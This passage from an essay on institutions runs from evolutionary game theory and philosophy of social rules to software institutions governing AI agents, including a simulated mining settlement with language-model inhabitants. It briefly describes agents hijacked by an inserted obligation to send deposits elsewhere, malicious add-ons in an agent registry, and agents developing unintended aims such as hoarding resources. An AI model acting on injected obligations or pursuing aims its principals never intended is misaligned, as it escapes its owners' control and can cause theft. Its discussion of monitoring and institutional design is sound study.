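Dove: 0 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The type that does better leaves more offspring, so the shares settle only when both do equally well. Setting 4 − 5p equal to 2 − 2p gives p = 2/3, so two thirds of the animals play Hawk, and both types average 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. As long as the loss from an injury exceeds the value of the prize, the share of Hawks equals the prize divided by the loss. In Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, for example, a prize of 2 and a loss of 10 produce 20% Hawks.

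Animals that never fought would average 2, half the prize. Injuries account for the missing 4/3. Two Hawks meet in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of contests, and injury in each of these fights lowers the pair's total payoff by 6, or an average of 3 per animal.

In a third strategy, which biologists call Bourgeois, an animal fights if it arrived first (the owner) and yields if it came second (the intruder). Each animal is the owner in half of its contests. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner takes 4 and the intruder takes 0, so each averages 2 and neither gets hurt. A lone Hawk among them meets an owner half the time and fights it for an average of −1. The other half of the time it meets an intruder, which yields the whole 4, so the Hawk averages (−1 + 4)/2 = 1.5. A lone Dove gets nothing from an owner and shares with an intruder, so it averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The general formulas from the University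 of Maryland give the rest of the table, which shows what the strategy on the left earns against the one at the top.

| | Hawk | Dove | Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Biologists want to know whether a population can resist newcomers with a different strategy. Write W(y, x) for what strategy y earns against x. As Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, explain, x is evolutionarily stable if every alternative y earns less against x than x does. If some y earns exactly as much, x must do better against y than y does against itself:

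W(y, x) < W(x, x), or

W(y, x) = W(x, x) and W(y, y) < W(x, y)

Bourgeois passes the test, since against Bourgeois animals a Hawk earns 1.5 and a Dove earns 1, while another Bourgeois animal earns 2. The population of two thirds Hawks and one third Doves fails it. A Bourgeois animal that enters this population earns 2/3 × (−0.5) + 1/3 × 3 = 2/3, the same as the Hawks and Doves. But Bourgeois animals earn 2 from one another, while the Hawks and Doves average only 4/3 against them, so the owner rule spreads.

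An animal can follow this convention without respecting property or even having the concept, but the convention lasts only if injuries are bad enough relative to the prize. If the prize rises to 8 and an injury still subtracts 6, a lone Hawk among Bourgeois animals averages 4.5 while they average 4, and the convention collapses. Under the original payoffs, a convention that the intruder fights and the owner yields would also give everybody 2 and hold off Hawks and Doves equally well. The players only need some difference between them that both can recognise. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) showed that such a difference will usually settle a contest without escalation, though fights still occur when the contestants have imperfect information about it.

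### The speckled wood butterfly

The speckled wood became a well-known example of the owner rule. Males wait in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, found that residents, the males holding a patch, got about twice as many matings as other males. In a field experiment published in 1978, Nicholas Davies netted owners, waited for another male to take over each patch, and then released the original owner. The new owner won every time, after a brief contest in the air. This looked like a convention, since the original owner lost simply because he was now the latecomer.

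According to Leimar and McNamara, later work did not confirm the finding. When an owner left temporarily and another male moved in, the original owner usually won the patch back. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer and were more likely to win. Leimar and McNamara think owners usually win because they fight better or have more reason to keep going. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* reports that winners and losers already behaved differently before the contest.

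Fighting may not even do butterflies much harm. They have no teeth or horns, and *Uncertainty about flying conspecifics causes territorial contests of the Old World swallowtail* notes that biologists have often treated their contests as wars of attrition, in which each male uses up his own energy until one gives up. If losing does a butterfly little harm, the condition that the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the prize may not hold.

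The game's mathematics still holds, but the butterfly is now poor evidence that any animal uses the convention. Owners would nearly always win if the males followed a convention, but also if the stronger males became owners. Davies was right to keep the same contestants and change which one arrived first, and researchers could start with the same test to find out why a group of programs left one another's property alone.

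### Rules in equilibrium

Hindriks and Guala (2014) argue in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* that an institution is a rule in equilibrium. A rule alone is not enough, because people ignore many rules. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, but nobody had tried to enforce it for a long time when ministers proposed repealing it in 2010. On some American highways the official limit is 65 miles per hour, but the limit in equilibrium is about 75, because the police tolerate speeds up to that and drivers therefore stay below it.

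An equilibrium alone does not make an institution either. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium, but nobody would call it an institution. Hindriks and Guala therefore add three conditions. The players must face a coordination problem with several possible solutions, they must use a shared signal to choose among them, as drivers use a traffic light, and they must be able to represent the solution in symbols. The last condition excludes butterflies, which react to one fixed signal and cannot switch to another rule.

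By this test the coded clerk resembles the butterfly. The language-model clerk can respond to a change in its rulebook, so it meets at least part of Hindriks and Guala's condition. The economist Robert Sugden doubts that the condition is needed. He replies in *On ‘common-sense ontology’* that animals that can learn from reward can arrive at new conventions without symbols or collective acceptance, and he sees no reason for a scientific theory to fit everyday intuitions about what an institution is. If he is right, a group of trained clerks could develop conventions that none of them represented.

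Guala's doubt about constitutive rules, that they merely name patterns of behaviour, has a derivation behind it. Hindriks and Guala start with two players who both want to use a piece of land. Each follows an instruction: use it if you were there first, and otherwise don't. They summarise this as a single rule, that whoever first occupies land has the right to its exclusive use. Then they introduce a word, "property", and split the rule in two:

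If a person first occupies a piece of land, it is her property.

If a piece of land is her property, she has the right to its exclusive use.

Together, the two sentences have Searle's form "X counts as Y". But anyone can recover the original rule by deleting the word "property" and joining what remains of the two sentences, and people would behave the same way. On this view, institutional words reduce how much people have to think but create nothing new.

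Searle replied that the important step comes earlier. The players' instructions are to use the land or leave it alone, and neither includes a right. Hindriks and Guala add the right when they summarise the instructions. An owner doesn't have to use her land, and she can leave it unused and still keep everyone else off. Searle also compared driving with promising. His only reason to drive on the right-hand side is that everyone else does, but he must keep a promise even if most people break theirs.

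Searle seems right about the summary, since the two instructions can make it unwise to take the other player's field, but not wrong. Hindriks and Guala partly accept the point in *Understanding institutions* (2015), where they say that an account of institutions should be compatible with different theories of what makes rules binding, which leaves some other theory to explain why they bind. But Searle grants that promising would disappear if everybody always broke their word. The equilibrium theorist can explain why the institution survives, even if Searle better explains what a promiser owes.

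In the fund without people, programs could therefore share processing time for years by "first come, first served", though Searle would deny that they owned any of it. The dispute would affect whether a program that jumped the queue had wronged anyone, but not which program used the processor next.

### Institutions as incentives

The philosophers Smit, Buekens and du Plessis try to do without both statuses and rules. *Developing the Incentivized Action View of Institutional Reality* defines institutional facts by what they give people reason to do. Money is whatever people have reason to acquire in order to exchange it. Someone owns a pen if other people have reason not to interfere with her use of it. The view counts any reason to act, including a moral belief, as an incentive, so it does not assume that people are selfish.

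Smit and colleagues test their account on small imaginary islands without any existing institutions. In one case, two castaways each threaten to attack if the other crosses a line. If both threats are credible, the line is a border. In another, a powerful man, Jack, announces that he will use whatever he likes, and nobody can stop him. Smit and colleagues conclude that Jack owns everything on the island. Searle's supporters will reject this conclusion, because Jack seems to have control without any right, and the others would not be stealing if they ate the coconuts while he slept.

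In *Rules, Incentivization and the Ontology of Human Society*, Guzmán and Frasser (2017) object that the account covers too much, since bacteria also react to what would benefit or harm them. But a bacterium cannot be mistaken about a rule, because no other bacterium holds it to one. They suggest that the island border is at most a proto-institution, like the scent marks of wolves. In *Alone Together*, Butchard and D'Amico (2015) argue that incentives cannot account for genuinely collective action, and therefore cannot account for money or property. Smit and colleagues reject the criticism.

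On this view, as on Guala's, programs with goals could create money just by trading tokens. The view's implications are less clear for programs whose code makes it impossible for them to touch each other's memory. These programs have no reason to leave each other's memory alone, because they can't do anything else. By the definition, then, they may have no property, even though this kind of regimentation protects their memory completely.

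### Who pays for the punishment

Conventions like the owner rule need no police, because breaking them is its own punishment. A loan fund is more like the prisoner's dilemma, since a borrower who keeps the money is better off. Suppose that breaking a rule gains her 2 and the fine is 3, which she pays on top of whatever she gained. If q is the chance that the fund detects the breach and fines her, the breach is worth:

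2 − 3q

At q = 1/2 she expects to gain 0.5 by breaking the rule, so she breaks it. At q = 3/4 she would expect to lose 0.25. The fine deters her only if 3q is greater than 2, so the probability of detection must be above two thirds.

The calculation so far depends on somebody imposing the fine. Suppose that doing so lowers the punisher's payoff by 1, in time and effort, and that the money goes to the fund. Once the breach has happened, a self-interested punisher does nothing, because imposing the fine would only leave her worse off. The borrower can work this out, so she ignores the threat, however good the detection is.

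The members might fine the punisher 3 for neglecting her duty. She would then punish as long as her chance of paying that second fine was above one third, because the expected fine would exceed the 1 that punishing costs her. But somebody has to impose the second fine, which also costs 1, and that person needs a reason as well. The regress continues as long as every punisher acts only when it benefits her.

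Kant's devils might escape this problem by arranging the watchers in a circle, with each required to fine the one before her for any neglect. If all the others do their part and an idle watcher has more than a one-in-three chance of paying the fine, nobody gains by being idle, so universal watching is an equilibrium. Universal idleness is also an equilibrium, because a devil who punishes alone pays 1 and gets nothing for it. The devils can therefore keep the arrangement going once everyone takes part, but none of them has a reason to start it alone. It also unravels if everyone knows when the fund will close. Whoever should impose the last fine won't do so, because nobody will punish her for neglecting it, and the watcher before her then has no fine to fear either.

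Real groups often share the cost of punishment. Powers, in *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies*, criticises models in which each individual decides alone whether to punish and bears the full cost. In practice, he says, groups agree on rules for rewards and punishments and apply them together. If twenty members split a cost of 1 equally, each bears 0.05. A member could still refuse to contribute, but she would have less to gain by refusing.

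Powers therefore models an institution as two games, one in which members bargain over the rules and another in which they play under those rules. The first game needs rules too, which raises a different regress, about who makes the rules for making rules. He answers that it stops at things nobody can change, such as the laws of physics and the total resources available. This explains why the regress ends, but not who punishes members for breaking the rules.

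Borrowers may also have more than one reason to comply. Hindriks has since argued, against the philosopher Philip Pettit, that rules and self-interest often motivate people together. Pettit thinks that people ordinarily follow rules without calculating and that self-interest takes over when the stakes are high. On Hindriks's view, someone may resist cheating because she both fears disapproval and thinks cheating is wrong, when neither reason alone would have been enough.

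In the fund example, the expected fine at q = 1/2 is 1.5, which is 0.5 less than the gain. If a borrower's belief that she ought to repay counts for as much with her as a loss of 0.8, the total is 2.3 and she repays. She would do so at any detection rate above 0.4. Putting a number on the belief is a simplification, and Hindriks tries to avoid treating a norm as just another loss to weigh. But the example shows why members who care about the rules need less policing than programs that respond only to fines, which repay only while detection stays above two thirds.

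Hindriks also allows that an institution can exist when its rule motivates people too weakly to make them comply. For example, guests may feel they ought to bring wine to dinner and still arrive without any. Allowing for such cases helps address Rabinowicz's objection in *Are Institutions Rules in Equilibrium* (2018) that the rules of some institutions are not in equilibrium and are not meant to be.

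### A punisher that does not ask what it gains

A machine can end the regress about punishment more simply. The coded clerk adds a fine whenever it detects a breach, without comparing the cost of 1 with its own gain of 0, so nobody has to threaten the clerk or police those who would. If it detects 90% of breaches, a breach is worth 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 on average, so borrowers who know this will repay and the clerk will rarely have to fine anyone. The clerk's lack of a motive is an advantage here, because a punisher with interests of its own might skip the fine to save the cost.

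Punishment still takes someone's time or money, however, and someone can usually switch the clerk off. If the treasurer has to spend an hour on paperwork for each fine, she faces the same choice as the self-interested punisher and may disable the clerk for the afternoon. Borrowers who suspect this will look at her incentives instead of the clerk's code. The clerk ends the regress only if altering it is harder or more expensive than letting it run.

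It will also punish just as reliably when its rule is wrong. Let e be the chance that it fines a borrower who has done nothing wrong. She can now expect −3e from honesty and 2 − 3q from a breach, so the fine deters her only if:

q − e > 2/3

Suppose the clerk detects 80% of breaches, which would ordinarily be enough to deter them, but also fines 20% of honest borrowers. An honest borrower then loses 0.6 on average and a cheat loses 0.4, so the wrongful fines make cheating the better choice. Raising the fine from 3 to 30 would restore deterrence, but one honest borrower in five would lose 30.

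When the payment network fails and forty repayments arrive late, the clerk collects 120 in fines at a cost of 40. The fines deter nobody, since the borrowers could not have paid on time. A punisher who disliked spending her own time would probably have hesitated after the first few fines. That hesitation was the problem earlier, but here it would have given somebody time to ask what had happened. The clerk needs a substitute for it, such as a rule to stop and call the treasurer when more than five borrowers are late on one day.

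### Laws for robots and programs that read one another

The clerk punishes breaches after the fact, but a designer who controls all the agents can prevent them. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz examined this in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies: Off-line Design* (1995). Their social laws restrict what each agent may do in each situation, and the designer chooses them before the system starts. In one of their examples, robots move on a grid. If every robot has to travel round the same one-way circuit, none will collide, but a robot on a ten-by-ten grid may need 99 moves to reach the square just behind it. Without any law, it could get there in one move but might collide with another robot.

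A useful law has to avoid both problems. Shoham and Tennenholtz list the states that an agent might have to move between, and call a law useful if every agent can always find a permitted plan for doing so, whatever the other agents do within the law. They proved that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete in general, though some restricted cases are much easier. Checking a proposed law is reasonably quick, but every known method for finding one can, in the worst cases, take impractically long as the system gets larger. If the designer can include or leave out each of thirty prohibitions, there are 2³⁰ possible laws, or about a billion, and one more prohibition doubles the number.

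The robots need no motives of their own to obey, because the designer builds them to follow the rules. The proof shows that even with perfectly obedient robots and a complete description of their world, it can be very hard for the designer to find rules that stop them from interfering with one another and still let them do their jobs.

Tennenholtz later dropped the assumption that one designer controls everybody. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program to play a game on her behalf, and the programs can read one another's text. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, she gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two people playing this game once would each have a reason to cheat. But suppose each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and cheats otherwise.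 The texts match, so both players get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program cheats and she gets at most 1, so neither can gain by changing her program.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome of a one-shot game that gives each player at least as much as she could get even if the others tried to minimize her payoff. The threat works, like the clerk's fines, because when the time comes to carry it out, nobody decides whether doing so is worthwhile.

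If two players submit programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, an extra space at the end of a line in one program makes both cheat, even though both players wanted to cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a less brittle version in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if different people wrote them differently. In both versions, the programs need not want anything, though the people who submit them want the higher payoff.

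### Whether a payoff is a motive

A payoff is a number attached to an outcome, and it need not represent anything the agent wants. For the butterfly, it represents offspring. Males with a successful strategy leave more sons like themselves, and they don't have to want descendants or know they have any. For a person, economists use it to represent preferences. For a trained clerk, it might be the score that determined which settings were kept during training. The equations are the same in all three cases, so a proof that a rule is stable does not show whether anyone is motivated to follow it.

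The equations do require some way for payoffs to change behaviour. A borrower can foresee a fine and decide to repay. A program that learns can become less likely to repeat actions that lost it points, and researchers have trained agents that sanction one another in this way. Fines cannot change what a program with fixed code does, but they could still change which programs the fund has next year, if owners replace the ones that lose money. In that case the owners have the motive, and the payoff takes effect through their decisions.

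A rule can also be stable when none of the agents following it treat it as a reason to act. The Bourgeois strategy would survive whether its followers were animals acting on instinct, traders who calculated that it benefited them, or citizens who believed in property. Equilibrium models are therefore good evidence that conformity can last without independent motivation, but they are nearly useless for finding out which agents follow a rule because it is the rule.

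Modellers also leave out much of the work of running an institution. In the owner game, both contestants know who arrived first. But two programs on different computers may have clocks that disagree, so each records its own claim as the first. If that happened in one contest out of ten, both would fight in those contests, and the average payoff would fall from 2 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. Preventing these fights would require somebody to decide whose clock was right, and the game does not include that job. Designers of electronic institutions, the software environments that enforce rules on the agents inside them, have to provide for it explicitly.

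The modeller also fixes in advance what the players can do and what each result is worth. The punisher in the fund can only fine or not fine. She cannot ring the bank, propose a better rule or ask whether a payment that was sent on time but arrived late counts as late. A modeller could add "waive the fine" as a third choice, but would have to set the value of each waiver beforehand. After a network failure, forty borrowers and the rest of the members would be arguing about that value.

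## Software institutions and the agents built for them

Anyone who builds an institution in software has to settle details that game theorists leave out, such as whose clock decides which program arrived first. They also have to decide how to get agents to follow the rules, and whether the agents need goals of their own to do so. Computer scientists have been designing such systems since the 1990s. The early agents were small programs with goals that someone had typed in, and some of the newer ones are language models.

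### Preventing and punishing

The loan fund's clerk uses both standard methods, regimentation when it blocks second loans and enforcement when it fines late repayment. *Governing Governance* (King, 2016) illustrates the difference with train tickets. A railway can build a barrier that keeps people without tickets off the platform, or it can let everybody board and fine those who haven't paid.

Regimentation works even on agents that want nothing, which makes it attractive for machines, but King mentions two drawbacks. First, the designer must control something the act depends on. The clerk controls the ledger, so it can block a loan, but it can't make money arrive from a member's bank. Second, regimentation allows no exceptions, and sometimes people ought to break a rule, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. A member who needed a second loan for an urgent operation couldn't get one from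 a clerk that had no way to enter it. If the fund only fined members for second loans, she could borrow the money and pay the fine.

Enforcement needs further rules for people who ignore the first penalty. In King's example, if a passenger refuses to pay the fine, a guard throws them off the train. The fund could close the account of any member who ignores three fines. It doesn't need the member's cooperation to do this, so the series of penalties ends in regimentation. Software institutions can often end a series of penalties this way because they control the accounts through which everybody acts.

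### "Counts as" in a program

Before the clerk can block or fine anything, it has to recognise loans and repayments in the messages that reach it. Programmers often do this with Searle's formula, "X counts as Y in context C", which they write as a series of if-then rules:

The message "approve 17" from the clerk's account counts as approving application 17.

Approving an application counts as making a loan.

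A loan that is still unpaid after thirty days counts as a default.

The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave the formula a mathematical form in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996). They write A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". This means that, under the rules of s, B is true if A is true, but B need not be true elsewhere. The same transfer of 200 euros might count as a loan in the fund and as a gift at the tax office, and a program that dealt with both would have to keep the two conclusions separate.

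Jones and Sergot also distinguished power from permission. An agent has an institutional power if something it does counts as changing a status. Suppose the fund forbids its clerk to approve loans on Sundays, but the clerk approves one anyway. The rules could still treat the result as a loan, so the borrower would get her money even though the clerk broke a rule. The clerk had the power to make the loan but not permission. A stranger who sends the same message from another account lacks that power, so his message doesn't create a loan. A program that recorded only whether an action was allowed could not represent the Sunday loan correctly, because it would have to treat the loan as either void or proper.

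King explains that the same formula can express duties in two ways. An evaluative rule labels conduct as good or bad, for example "repaying after the first of the month counts as a violation". A modal rule creates a duty, for example "receiving a loan counts as taking on an obligation to repay by the first". The clerk would fine the same people under both. With the modal rule, a borrower can find out what it must do by looking up the entry for its obligation, whereas with the evaluative rule it has to search the rules for anything that would count as a violation.

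King also applies the formula to changes in the rules. A parliament's vote counts as enacting a law, and a two-thirds vote of the members could count as changing the fund's fine. His framework can check whether one set of rules complies with a higher one and search for the smallest changes that would make the lower set comply. In a case study, he compares British rules on storing phone records with an EU directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Hart gave officials the job of applying rules about legal change, and here a program without goals does part of that job. But somebody must first translate the laws into a form the program can process, and much of the legal argument will probably be about that translation.

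### Labels and purposes

Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, point out that in most such programs a status is little more than a label. Replacing the word "loan" with "blue" in every rule would not change the clerk's fines. An agent that reads the rules can learn which acts count as which statuses, but not what purpose a status serves.

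Cunha and colleagues imagine four agents, written by different programmers, that all have the goal of obtaining a book but describe it differently. Bob's goal is to "have a book", Alice's is to "get a book", and the other two use a French and a Portuguese verb. In a bookshop, a transfer counts as paying under a rule. But the rule doesn't link paying to obtaining a book, and an agent whose plan is to "remit" won't recognise "pay" as the same thing. Cunha and colleagues therefore attach purposes to each status. Bob looks up his goal, finds that it is a purpose of paying, and then finds that a transfer counts as paying. In a library, the same search would lead him to sign for a loan.

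Without purposes, each institution would need a separate rule for each agent's vocabulary. Four agents and four places to get a book would require sixteen rules, and a fifth agent would add four more. With purposes, the rules stay the same and only a separate list connecting statuses with goals has to change. Somebody still has to record that the French verb and the English one mean the same thing.

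The proposal gives agents a motive to use an institution, which is different from a motive to keep its rules. Bob pays because paying gets him the book. A borrower gets the money before she repays any of it, so her purpose in taking the loan is already satisfied and she needs another reason to repay. Cunha and colleagues say that a developer specifies the agents' purposes, whereas Searle's theory would require the agents to create them by agreement. Cunha and colleagues leave implementing the model to future work.

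### Checking acts from outside

In an electronic institution, agents can act only through channels that check each act against the rules. An early one copied the fish auction in the Spanish coastal town of Blanes. AMELI, which Marc Esteva and colleagues presented in 2004, is a general system for running such institutions. Each agent connects through a program called a governor, which tracks the current stage of the proceedings and passes on only the messages that the rules allow at that stage. For example, it can block a bid that arrives after a sale has closed.

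The governor needs no information about who wrote the agent or what the agent is trying to achieve. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes AMELI as enforcing its rules independently of what is inside the agents. It adds that researchers in this tradition treated that independence as a feature of the design, sometimes verifying it formally but not testing it by damaging or replacing the agents.

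A governor can check whether a message is of the right type and comes at the right time, but usually not whether it is true. A seller can describe old fish as fresh in a valid message. Two buyers can agree by telephone not to bid against each other, and the messages they send through their governors will still be valid. The institution can block invalid actions inside it, but enforcing a rule about the world outside requires inspectors or trustworthy reports.

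Rules can also be placed in the physical environment. In 2007 Porfírio Silva and Pedro Lima proposed institutional robotics, in which part of the control over a group of robots is in their shared surroundings instead of inside each robot. Suppose a warehouse marks an aisle as one-way with a painted arrow. Each robot only needs to be able to read arrows, and the staff can reverse the traffic by repainting the arrow. With the off-line social laws of Shoham and Tennenholtz, a designer would have to program the new direction into every robot.

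The arrow resembles the line of stones left from the tribe's wall in Smith and Searle's example. It can't stop a robot, so it works only on robots that respond to it. A few lines of code can produce that response, and the robot does not have to want orderly traffic. The dispute between Guala and Searle also applies to whether this response amounts to recognising the aisle as one-way.

### Whether an agent needs a reason to obey

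When agents can break a rule, their designers have to decide what would make them comply. Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum argued in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998) that an autonomous agent adopts a norm only if doing so serves a goal it already has. An agent can therefore recognise a norm without accepting it. A borrower program might recognise the fund's repayment rule, see that members who repay can borrow again, and accept the rule because it expects to need more loans.

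The drivers who slow down for speed cameras calculate at each camera, but the borrower might calculate only once, when it accepts the rule, and then repay every month without recalculating whether repaying is worthwhile. Similarly, Hart's salaried judge took up the law for the money, but he does not work out how each verdict will affect his salary.

The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen and colleagues presented in 2001, is named for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. It represents each as a set of rules that can produce goals or conclusions, and it ranks the rules to settle conflicts between them. The program repeatedly applies the highest-ranked rule whose condition is met and whose result doesn't contradict anything it has already accepted.

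Take a borrower in the fund without people. It owes ten hours of processing time today and has exactly ten, which it could also use to finish a job of its own. It has these rules:

Belief 1: If I repay today, I cannot finish the job today.

Belief 2: If I finish the job today, I cannot repay today.

Obligation 1: Repay today.

Obligation 2: If I cannot repay today, tell the clerk.

Desire: Finish the job today.

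Both versions below rank beliefs highest, since the program should not plan to do what it believes is impossible. They differ only in how they order obligations and desires.

| Step | Obligations above desires | Desires above obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopts "repay" | Adopts "finish the job" |
| 2 | Concludes that it cannot finish the job | Concludes that it cannot repay |
| 3 | Drops the desire | Drops obligation 1 |
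| 4 | Has no more rules to apply | Adopts "tell the clerk" |

BOID's designers call an agent with the first ranking social and one with the second selfish. But even the selfish program tells the clerk that it won't repay. It has no desire to tell the clerk, but it complies because no desire conflicts with the obligation. So in BOID an obligation can produce an action without serving any other goal, which Conte and colleagues' theory rules out for an autonomous agent. They could reply that the BOID program isn't autonomous in their sense, because its designer accepted all future obligations on its behalf by choosing the ranking.

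Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, also let a stronger commitment block an action that would interfere with it. In their model, however, a norm affects an agent mainly through the agent's expectations about rewards. An obligation to repay matters because the agent expects something to happen if it doesn't repay. They add that norms can make new actions possible, as when a rule gives the treasurer the power to waive fines. Rules can also help an agent that can't work out the best action for itself. A supermarket, for example, accommodates only one of the many valid ways to conclude a sale, which saves customers and staff a lot of thinking.

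The social BOID program comes closest to following a rule simply because it is a rule. If the fund deletes the obligation to repay, the program finishes its job, and if the fund adds a new obligation, the program adopts it without any change to its desires. But it would adopt a bad obligation just as readily, so anyone who could insert "send all deposits to account 9" into its list of obligations would control it. An agent built on Conte and colleagues' principle might reject that instruction because it served none of the agent's goals. The same test, however, would let the agent drop the repayment rule once it no longer needed loans.

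### Motives that nobody intended

Designers in this tradition could usually read an agent's goals in its code. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues that they may not be able to do this for agents that operate on the open internet, learn from one another and keep what they learn. Like *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, the paper draws on Talcott Parsons, but Ruan keeps a version of Parsons's idea that members of a society absorb its norms, and treats it as a hypothesis about AI agents.

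On this hypothesis, an owner first shapes an agent's stored memory and settings through long interaction, then releases it with a permanent identity and a deposit that it can lose by misbehaving. Other agents and economic incentives continue to change its stored state, and it may develop aims that no single principal (a person or organisation it acts for) intended. For example, a program whose owner told it to finish jobs cheaply might learn from other agents to hoard processing time. It would then have independent motivation, though perhaps not one that anyone wanted.

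Ruan proposes three tests of whether an agent has really absorbed a norm. The agent should resist pressure to break the norm, behave consistently in unfamiliar situations, and respond differently to moral criticism than to arbitrary pressure. So far there is little evidence that agents pass. Ruan cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which posts urging others to act were more likely to attract replies that enforced norms. The reported correlation is about 0.09, so the type of post accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Ruan also reports that another researcher attributes such patterns partly to how the site's feed works.

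Ruan says that institutions should monitor agents whether or not they can develop motives that nobody intended. If agents can, somebody has to notice when those motives become dangerous. If they can't, they have no inner commitment to the rules, and institutions have to control them from outside. Both arguments are reasonable. A simple monitor would compare an agent's recent behaviour with its past behaviour and alert a person if the two differed enough.

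Fines in Ruan's design can work on an agent that doesn't care about them, because they reach the owner, who does. This depends on the owner being honest. Attackers put 1,184 malicious add-ons into the registry for OpenClaw, a popular framework for such agents. Somebody who builds an agent to steal won't correct it for stealing. Ruan also scored OpenClaw's institutions against a checklist derived from Parsons. Enforcement got 2 points out of 4 and adjudication got none, which Ruan compares to a city with police but no courts. If the loan fund had no adjudication, the forty members whose payments the network failure delayed would pay their fines and have nowhere to complain.

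### Copperhollow's tribunal

Marsden and colleagues at the company Taniwha AI tested separately what an institution's rules and its members each contribute to it. Their preprint describes Copperhollow, a simulated mining settlement whose inhabitants are programs. Whenever an inhabitant tries to do something, a ledger program checks the attempt against the state of the simulated world. It then either records the act in the settlement's history or rejects it with a coded reason.

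In half the project, the researchers kept the inhabitants' design fixed and varied how the institution handled evidence. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine face at night, and the face collapses days later. A tribunal, which is a fixed series of checks, then decides who or what was to blame. Its examiners don't look closely at a face they already believed was failing, so they can miss the saboteurs' tool marks.

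The researchers added one rule. Each warning about a face now carried a record of the reading it had replaced. The tribunal could therefore distinguish a face that had been getting worse for weeks from one that had suddenly become dangerous overnight, and a sudden change led to a close examination. They compared the tribunal with and without the rule in eleven simulated histories, which contained 107 verdicts on sabotaged faces:

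| | Correct | Unexplained | Innocent party blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The rule turned forty false accusations into correct verdicts, and the tribunal did not decline to decide any more often. Results improved in six of the eleven histories and got worse in none. The researchers wrote down the designs of their other experiments in advance, but this one repeated a repair they had already seen work in one history, so they knew roughly what to expect.

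Their main prediction was that an institution losing its evidence would become less decisive before it became less accurate. The prediction failed in two opposite ways. When they deleted the record of earlier readings from half or more of the warnings, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 out of 102, but the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before, and one routine measure of its health improved. When they stopped the tribunal from consulting the inhabitants' beliefs, it became slightly more accurate and made no false accusations.

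The inhabitants' beliefs misled the tribunal most when the physical evidence was poor. When the tool marks were illegible, a tribunal that could consult beliefs blamed an innocent party in 60 of 102 cases and left the other 42 unexplained. A tribunal that could not consult them left all 102 unexplained. But no inhabitant had ever seen a saboteur at work, so these beliefs were only background suspicions. Where possible, the researchers then gave one inhabitant a true memory of each crime. Correct identifications increased in nine of the eleven histories, and none of the 32 verdicts based on a witness named the wrong person.

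### Replacing the inhabitants

In the other half of the project, the researchers kept the institution the same and interfered with its inhabitants, five programs with duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. They had named in advance five properties that should hold. There should be one accepted history, and every invalid act should be refused with a reason. An inhabitant should be able to recover its duties from the institution's records alone. The ledger should never accept the same work twice or accept a false claim that a duty was complete.

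When the researchers removed the filter that decided which observations the inhabitants remembered, the inhabitants' average number of beliefs rose from about 800 to about 44,000, and their accepted acts over a simulated week fell from about 17 to about 6. In another test, the researchers killed all the inhabitants' processes in the middle of a task and restarted them ten simulated minutes later. The inhabitants learned their duties from the institution's records. The ledger accepted the first new act twenty minutes after the shutdown and did not accept any work twice.

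The researchers also told the inhabitants about a load of ore that did not exist. Inhabitants set to trust the source, and those without any check on it, made about 900 attempts per run to act on this information, while those set to distrust it made none. The ledger refused all 5,455 attempts across six runs. The institution therefore kept the falsehood out of its history but did not stop inhabitants from spending their week trying to act on it.

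Finally, the researchers replaced the inhabitants with a panel run by a DeepSeek language model, which had no memory apart from what the institution gave it. The five properties held again. In twelve runs, the panel claimed 2,581 times to have completed a duty, and none of the claims was false. This is good evidence about the panel but almost none about whether the ledger would have caught a false claim, because it never received one. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the property as having held without being tested under load.

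Two more results counted against the researchers' own design. They had predicted that their original inhabitants would treat guesses cautiously, but in each of three runs, one guess led an inhabitant to keep trying to haul ore it had already delivered, and the ledger refused it between 813 and 836 times. Nothing in the program made a refusal affect the next decision. When somebody else had reserved a resource, the original inhabitants tried to use it 42, 41 and 39 times in three runs, whereas the panel stopped after one, one and three refusals. The panel may have understood the refusals, but its slower pace could also explain the difference, and the researchers leave the question open.

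Each condition in this half had only three runs, with one institution and one replacement model. Outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiment because the company has not released the software. Marsden and colleagues also consider the objection that the ledger only did what they built it to do when it refused invalid acts. They compare it to a database, whose designers intend it to stay consistent but still have to find out whether it does under pressure. That is a fair answer for the 5,455 refusals, since a bug could have let some of those acts through, but it doesn't cover deliberate attacks. No inhabitant had a goal that rewarded getting round the institution, and the researchers say their results do not show what would happen if one did.

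### Who kept Copperhollow going

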